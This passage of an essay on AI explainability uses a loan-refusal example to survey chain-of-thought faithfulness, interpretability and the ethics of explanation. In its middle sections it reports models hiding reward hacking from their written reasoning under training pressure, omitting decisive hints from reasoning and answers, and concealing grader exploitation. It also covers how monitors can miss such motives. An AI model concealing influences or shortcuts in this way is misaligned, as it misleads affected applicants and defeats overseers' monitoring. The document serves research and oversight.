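indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researchers measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it. They used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without naming it. The metadata influenced the answer mostly directly, while the black squares did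 so mostly through the reasoning.

In the loan case, the hint could be the applicant's postcode. With a postcode from a wealthy area, the model might write mainly about her steady job. With her real postcode, it writes mainly about her debts, and this reasoning leads to a refusal. Everything in the text is true and the text helped cause the decision, but it omits that the model focused on her debts only because of where she lives.

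Zaman and Srivastava are right that such a text is different from a false one, and the difference is of some use to her. Paying off her debts might help if the model took them into account, but would be a waste of money if it ignored them altogether.

But their defence doesn't make the explanation adequate for her. The hint tests consider only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so reasoning that omits the hint omits a deciding factor. If she would have got the loan with a different postcode, an explanation that leaves out the postcode gives her no basis for a discrimination complaint. She may also pay off her debts and be refused again, like the family in Arunkumar's study who got a correct but partial reason. American credit law allows incomplete explanations only if they include the principal reasons, and the Court of Justice requires that the person can understand which of her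 data the system used. An explanation that omits the deciding factor fails both standards, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

The models in this study were small, and none was a reasoning model. Zaman and Srivastava expect similar results from larger models but did not test them.

### What training does to the text

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the result, so the model can write whatever helps it get there and is neither rewarded nor punished for mentioning everything that influenced its answer. If the reward also depends on the content of the reasoning, training can encourage or discourage the model from mentioning those influences.

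Google estimated this effect from an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The behaviour in question was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

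In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

A bank could cause the same omission with good intentions. Suppose its compliance department finds chains of thought that mention applicants' neighbourhoods, and has the model trained to stop mentioning them. The model may still use neighbourhoods in its decisions, but its reasoning would no longer show it. The bank would do better to penalise decisions that change when only the postcode changes, and leave the reasoning alone.

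Rewarding models directly for openness has only partly worked. Barez and colleagues cite an attempt to penalise inconsistent reasoning during training. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible but unfaithful accounts. Cheah and colleagues found that models that learned to disclose one kind of influence when explaining a decision often failed to disclose another.

### What users see

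Most people never read the full chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model. Google introduced summaries for Gemini in 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4, using a smaller model to condense long reasoning. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 can't hide the text, because anyone who runs the model sees everything it writes.

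A summary of the model's reasoning may leave out the one sentence that mattered. If the model wrote three pages about income and debts and one line about the applicant's street, even a good summary would probably drop that line. The reader then can't tell whether the model never considered the street or the summary omitted it. The tests described so far mostly examined the reasoning itself, so their results may be too favourable for people who see only a summary.

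The final answer often reveals even less than the reasoning. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning and then left them out of the answer they gave the user. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines this gap and notes that a chain of thought is less useful for oversight if models filter what they pass on. In the bank's case, the model might list the applicant's street as a concern in its reasoning, then write about her credit history in the letter it sends her as its final answer.

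If the bank runs an open-weight model, it can partly address this by storing the full reasoning with each decision and comparing it with the letter before sending the letter. Where the two differ, the bank can at least use the reasoning to decide what to test. If the bank rents a model whose provider returns only summaries, the bank and any authority that asks for the record may have only those summaries to compare with the letter.

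## Checking a model's account against its internal workings

When a bank checks a refusal letter against the model's stored reasoning, it is comparing two texts by the same model, and both could leave out the applicant's postcode even if it affected the decision. Whoever runs the model can also record its internal activity while it processes her file, and compare that record with the letter.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. Researchers can check a model's account against these numbers, called activations, but nobody can read them directly. Even a single artificial neuron is hard to label, because it usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or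 a number ending in 6.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The method replaces part of the model with a more readable imitation, built here from 30 million features. Software then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its points are the features active on that prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each feature drives the next and lead to the word the model produces.

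For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. In the path for rough size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for only the last digits, a feature for adding a 6 to a 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own way of adding during training without anyone describing it.

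A tester who only changed the numbers and reran the model would probably not have noticed that its account was false. Carrying the 1 gives the same sums, so the account still predicts the model's answers. Parcalabescu and Frank pointed out this gap in tests of behaviour, and inspecting the model's internal workings has now revealed an example. The parallel paths are also the kind of computation that Barez and colleagues think a step-by-step text cannot properly describe.

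A check can also show that the reason a model gave was at least one of the real reasons for its answer. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the answer and contributed to it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis it had also represented.

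Suppressing features in this way is essential because the graph describes the imitation, not the model itself. The imitation is imperfect, and each graph includes "error" points, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features fail to capture. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the original model. In the loan example, a researcher could suppress the features for the applicant's neighbourhood and see whether the model's answer changes from "refuse" to "grant".

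But the method often yields no useful answer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases they published were selected from these successes. A bank could not promise this kind of explanation to every applicant it refuses.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

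A model's wrong account of how it did one sum does not settle whether models have any special access to themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model with such access should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence.

Binder and colleagues gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out the continuation or any reasoning. Before special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, trained another model on 30,000 questions about the first one, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

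| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training examples did not help the outsider much. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had apparently not just memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

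*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ, for instance in their training data. Testing each pair in both directions rules out the possibility that one model is just more capable, but each could still be badly suited to learning the other's habits. The experiment with changed behaviour doesn't compare two models, and its result is harder to dismiss.

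Even if the advantage is real, it concerns small facts. The trained models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict this about itself, and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. An applicant would most want an advantage here, because whether a postcode swayed a loan decision seems much closer to this question than to the second character of "Fuji".

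Asking a model how it would act also has little practical use when one can run it and see, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A model's self-knowledge would be more useful if it covered things that running the model can't reveal, such as what was active inside it when it made a decision.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by changing a Claude model's activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents "all caps". Lindsey then added this list to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

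In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected concept and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this only about 20% of the time, even when the injection was in the best layer and had the right strength. Other models did worse.

Lindsey sets three conditions for a self-report besides accuracy. A model may correctly write that it is a transformer just because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own network. The report must change if the internal state changes, and that influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not just output the planted word. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

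Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Lindsey made the model's reply begin with an unsuitable word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activity when it judges whether an output was its own. It also means that an experimenter can make a model claim an intention it never had.

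### What detecting an injection proves

A 20% detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore credit a model with awareness only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't. They separately count how often it names the right concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on a Qwen model and a Llama model, using 821 concepts. Both models detected a substantial share of the injections. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection, and Llama raised none in 50. With so few trials, the actual false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

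The injection itself may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and trials without an injection cannot rule this out. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of such a bias at some layers. They also found that models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". A model that can detect something unusual but cannot identify it would be of little use to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused.

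In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to locate a change in its own activations rather than answer a yes-or-no question. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers disturbed its activations at one of them, and it had to identify which one. It succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing.

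That result is less impressive than it looks because the altered sentence is easy to find. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify it from the activations at the point where the model answers. The probe was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, it already reached 98.3% while the model was still guessing. Even in an untrained network with random weights, it reached 37.2%. A strong disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, and the model may only have learned to detect that trace.

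The finished model's accuracy also depended on where the disturbance was, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved it from the first layer to the seventh. Rubin and colleagues do not rule out introspection, since they cannot show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. They cite two further critiques from 2026. In one, models could solve some introspection tasks from clues in the input or by noticing that something was abnormal. In the other, accurate reports about an internal signal relied on other information that happened to accompany it.

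These experiments are some evidence that models can occasionally report on their own activity. They do not justify trusting the explanation in a particular refusal letter, because a model can notice a planted disturbance several times the normal strength much more easily than the ordinary influence of an address.

### Training a model to read activations

Researchers can also train a language model to interpret activations. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about them in plain language, using examples from conversations where the answer is known. For example, if a hidden instruction told a model to talk about quantum mechanics, the interpreting model should be able to work that out from the activations alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that other researchers have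 used labelled examples to train models to explain what a feature represents or to predict how a specially trained version of a model will behave.

This approach needs known answers, but the most interesting facts about a model's computation are still unknown. The readers can also give fabricated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some readers and found that rewording a question shifted the readers' scores by as much as 10%. One reader, asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, gave a fabricated reason involving memorable brand names. A question about postcodes could also lead such a reader to report postcodes where there are none.

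Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed a method without questions or known answers, which they call a natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

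FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the description is no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the average leaves an error of 1 and the description reduces it to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that raise the FVE, and the systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

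The method has already exposed an influence that a model did not mention. When asked for a random odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42. Its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, but its response did not mention this. The translated activations included both the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that this was a test. The reward appeared to have changed the answer, like the unmentioned postcode in the loan decision.

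### How to check a translation

Nobody can check such a description against the truth, because nobody knows independently what an activation contains. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, gives this as the reason for testing descriptions by reconstruction. If another model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain some information about the activation.

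But the two copies could score well by developing a private code that looks like English but means something else. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A description can also score well overall and still contain false statements. The descriptions often made false claims about the text that the model was reading, and further training did not make these rarer. For a passage on Korean royal history, a description might name a historical source that the passage did not contain. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions at several neighbouring words. When the researchers deleted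 claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

These error rates all apply to claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. If a description of the loan model's activity mentions a bankruptcy, for example, the bank can check the applicant's file. But the bank has no record against which to check a claim that the model distrusts the applicant's street, and the error rate for such claims is unknown.

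A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In the odd-number case, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured a cause of the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur on the public version of the model. In another case, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

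Investigators can also compare the translation with the results of another method. Researchers had Opus 4.6 do a calculation with a tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool disagreed. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same.

The researchers also tried the method on a model whose hidden motive they knew. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in its grading system and to conceal this. AI agents investigating the model found the motive more often with translations than without them, even when they had no access to its training data. But translations from a later layer revealed only some of the odd habits the motive produced, not the motive itself, so an investigator who picks the wrong layer could wrongly conclude that a model has no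 hidden motive.

### From full explanations to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Explaining the mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

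Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Two leading groups have therefore stopped pursuing a full account as their main goal for now. This may matter less for explanation requirements than it seems, because the Court of Justice does not ask for a description of every step. A tool that reliably showed whether an address had influenced a decision would be enough for many complaints.

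The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey's update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Simpler tools are improving as well. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses one linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call their results preliminary. The lens produces a list of concepts, which conveys less than a paragraph would, but a linear calculation has less scope than a language model to introduce false details.

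### Who can look inside

All these methods need access to the model's activations, and most also need the ability to change them. The developer has both, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and finished translators for several popular open models. A bank that runs one of these models could translate its activations at the word just before "refuse" and check whether the translation mentions the applicant's address.

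Some banks are interested in monitoring AI through its internal mechanisms. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for doing this. Smaller lenders may find the work too expensive. Training a translator for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after a separate preparatory stage. The translator then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A bank would have to choose which tokens to examine in a longer text, and could miss an important one.

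A bank that rents its model over the internet usually receives only text and perhaps some probabilities, so it cannot use these methods. The applicant has even less to work with, because she sees only the letter. Even an authority that checks the letter under the Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets would need the developer's cooperation, because the bank has no activations to hand over.

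## Whether explanations do what they are required for

Checking whether an explanation is true costs a bank time and money, so the bank can fairly ask what explanations achieve.

### What explanations are for

Supporters of the requirement want explanations to serve different people. Floridi and colleagues appeal partly to the autonomy of the people affected. An explanation may also help a loan officer or a developer find errors, or help an applicant contest a refusal. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) note in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that some people also value transparency for its own sake, as a "right to know".

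*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases its moral case on what people can do with explanations. One example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its schoolteachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their ratings, and the teachers could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

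Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes corrected. The interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. This interest amounts to a right if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

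Evidence of unfair treatment may not be enough for people to object to a decision if they aren't given the reasons for it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father like his. Someone who learns only that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To object, she needs to know why the employer considers the score relevant.

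Vredenburgh has in mind a different kind of explanation from the one the Court of Justice requires. The bank would state its general rules and the reasons for them, and tell people what usually helps borrowers repay. It would not have to reconstruct how the model reached a particular refusal. Free advisers, like caseworkers in a welfare office, would help people use the information.

An Australian welfare program shows that knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to challenge it. The government's software checked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing, the software would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could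 show that their notices were wrong without an individual explanation.

This works when the rule itself is at fault. It would have been less useful to CK, the Austrian woman with two contradictory credit assessments, because she needed to know what had happened in her own case.

Vredenburgh also relies on software that approximates a complex model with simple rules, and rightly calls such explanations possible and cheap, but the tests of attribution methods give little reason to assume they are accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and would forbid opaque procedures in some high-stakes decisions if people could not learn how to meet the rules. The explanation could be more abstract where an institution distributes benefits rather than harms or entitlements.

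*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, rejects most versions of the right, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. Vredenburgh's argument also has limits that support the sceptics. Explaining why an agency stopped someone's benefits cannot help restore them unless the person can appeal. And if too few people can get a good education or a loan, creating more opportunities may be better than explaining to everyone how to compete for the few there are.

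According to a summary in MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends explanations on the grounds that those who govern others must use their power in a way that people can know about and challenge. This defense doesn't depend on what one person can do with an explanation. It is a good argument against opaque software in a tax office but a weaker one against opaque software in a bank, which has power over its applicants without governing them.

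### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that a refused loan needs explaining but denies that this has anything to do with AI. A child owes her father an explanation for hitting her brother but not for suddenly starting to dance, and it would be odd to require that children themselves be explicable. On this view, harmful decisions require explanation, whether a person or a machine makes them.

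Requiring all AI to be explainable would also get in the way of useful software. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that the program can't do harm, because if both it and the operator miss a cardiac arrest, the operator would have missed it without the program too. But Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators with the program might stop listening for signs themselves.

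Floridi and colleagues can accept most of this, since their recommendation covers only socially significant decisions. Robbins replies that a principle restricted in this way is no longer about AI. On either view, the loan applicant should still get an explanation, because Robbins lists refusing a loan among the decisions that need one.

An explanation lets a loan officer control a model only if the officer can tell good reasons from bad ones. If the model refused someone for being short and living in the wrong neighbourhood, the officer should overrule it. If the reason was a high ratio of debt to savings, the officer can let the refusal stand. The "catch" in Robbins's title is that a bank that already knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program, which needs no machine learning and is easy to explain.

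This overlooks the difference between knowing which facts may count and knowing how much they should count. A bank can be sure that income and debt are fair grounds for a decision and still not know whether to lend to someone who earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000. Past loans contain information about that, and machine learning can extract it. The bank could use the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends. The catch is therefore an objection to opaque models for loans, but not to learning from data.

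Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the system. An applicant who learns that her debts are high relative to her income can't judge whether they are high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. Vredenburgh's free advisers could help the applicant judge this. Robbins thinks the applicant should sometimes get an explanation so that she can contest a decision or find out how to change it, but treats these as separate goals, so the catch doesn't apply to them.

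### Accuracy in place of reasons

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by trusting a convincing explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved this false.

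Perhaps hospitals should test AI systems as they test drugs and use each one only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, whether or not anyone can explain it. Choosing an interpretable system over a more accurate one could then lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since even a very accurate system doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it.

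A model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die shows why testing accuracy may not be enough. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was correct at the hospitals that supplied the data because they sent such patients straight to intensive care. If another hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. Defenders of black boxes rightly respond that the hospital should test the model on the exact decision it has to make. But a test on the old records would have shown only that the predictions were good. People noticed the problem because they could see how a readable version of the model treated asthma.

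*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make better ones. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

The argument from accuracy is weaker for loans. A patient and a doctor both want the patient to recover, whereas an accurate credit model mainly benefits the lender. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence of accuracy for the people who ask for an explanation.

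Some bioethicists object to making explicability a fifth principle because, in their view, it matters only as a way to help doctors avoid harm, respect patients' choices and treat patients fairly, which the four older principles already require. A defender can reply that a principle needn't be an ultimate goal. On one reading, the older four connect conflicting moral theories to decisions in a clinic. Explicability can do the same, because supporters of any plausible theory can agree that professionals must understand their tools well enough to answer for the results.

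This disagreement matters in practice because, if explicability has no value in itself, a bank could stop giving explanations once it had shown that testing prevents harm and discrimination as well as explanations do. The reply allows for explicability as a fifth principle, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy anyone should give up for it.

### How well people know their own reasons

A loan officer can also give false reasons. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They cite a researcher who thinks human credit checkers favour well-groomed applicants over dishevelled ones, though no refusal letter would mention this. Judges must give reasons, but appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's impression of whether a witness was telling the truth.

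*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic evidence on this subject. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. Asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

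In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Learning pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" raised the share who gave the expected answer, such as Tide for a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They could still remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason.

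Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour without observing its causes. They name a plausible cause, and they are right when it happens to be the real one. By this account, a loan officer would correctly report the influence of an applicant's debts but miss the influence of his unshaven face. Madsen and colleagues described language models similarly.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but no experimental research programme was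 continuing its work. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection concerns the process of deciding. This objection may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know the causes.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but object to demands to reveal a system's internal workings. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision without a scan of her brain. They think an explanation of an algorithm's decision should likewise give the factors that counted and how heavily, or what would have changed the outcome. They criticise a House of Lords committee for proposing to delay the use of neural networks in important areas until their decisions can be fully explained. They think the standard for explanations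 should rise with the stakes and be the same for people and machines, unless machines become far more accurate and fair than people.

The public may be applying a double standard without noticing. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

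Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. An applicant who can't learn the reasons for a loan decision has grounds to complain whether a loan officer or a model made it. American credit law already treats the two alike, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions.

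The first premise is also open to challenge. Other people can examine the background to a loan officer's decision, such as the bank's lending manual, the officer's training and the habits of the branch. That background can explain a refusal even if the officer can't. A model also learns from human decisions, but nothing guarantees that it has picked up the norms behind them.

There can also be good reasons to ask more of machines than of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Another reason is that a model is easier to test. A bank can run a model on the same file a thousand times with different postcodes, but it can't make a loan officer forget an applicant. Since the real reasons for a model's decision are so much easier to find, it is fair to expect more effort to find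 them.

### What readers do with explanations

Robbins wants explanations to let users overrule a system when it is wrong. Experiments have tested whether explanations do this, and the results have been mostly disappointing.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions. Only some participants could see how the model weighted each fact.

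People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but there was no sign that they followed its advice more closely when that would have helped them. When the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct the mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. Being able to simulate a model is therefore not the same as being able to catch its errors, although researchers often judge explanations by how well they help people simulate the model.

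In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results only when the AI was better than both the person and the team, so anything that increased people's trust in it would help. Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged reviews of beer and books and answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI's recommendations helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

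Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each clinician saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

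| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have been most useful with the biased model, because they could show that it relied on the wrong parts of the image. The improvement there was about two points, which could easily be chance. The format may be partly to blame, since a heat map shows which areas the model relied on but leaves the clinician to work out why. A sentence stating that the model had diagnosed pneumonia because of the patient's age would have been much easier to reject.

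Language models can write convincing explanations, but these can lead people to trust wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A bank that uses software to remove contradictions from its model's explanations may therefore be removing a useful warning.

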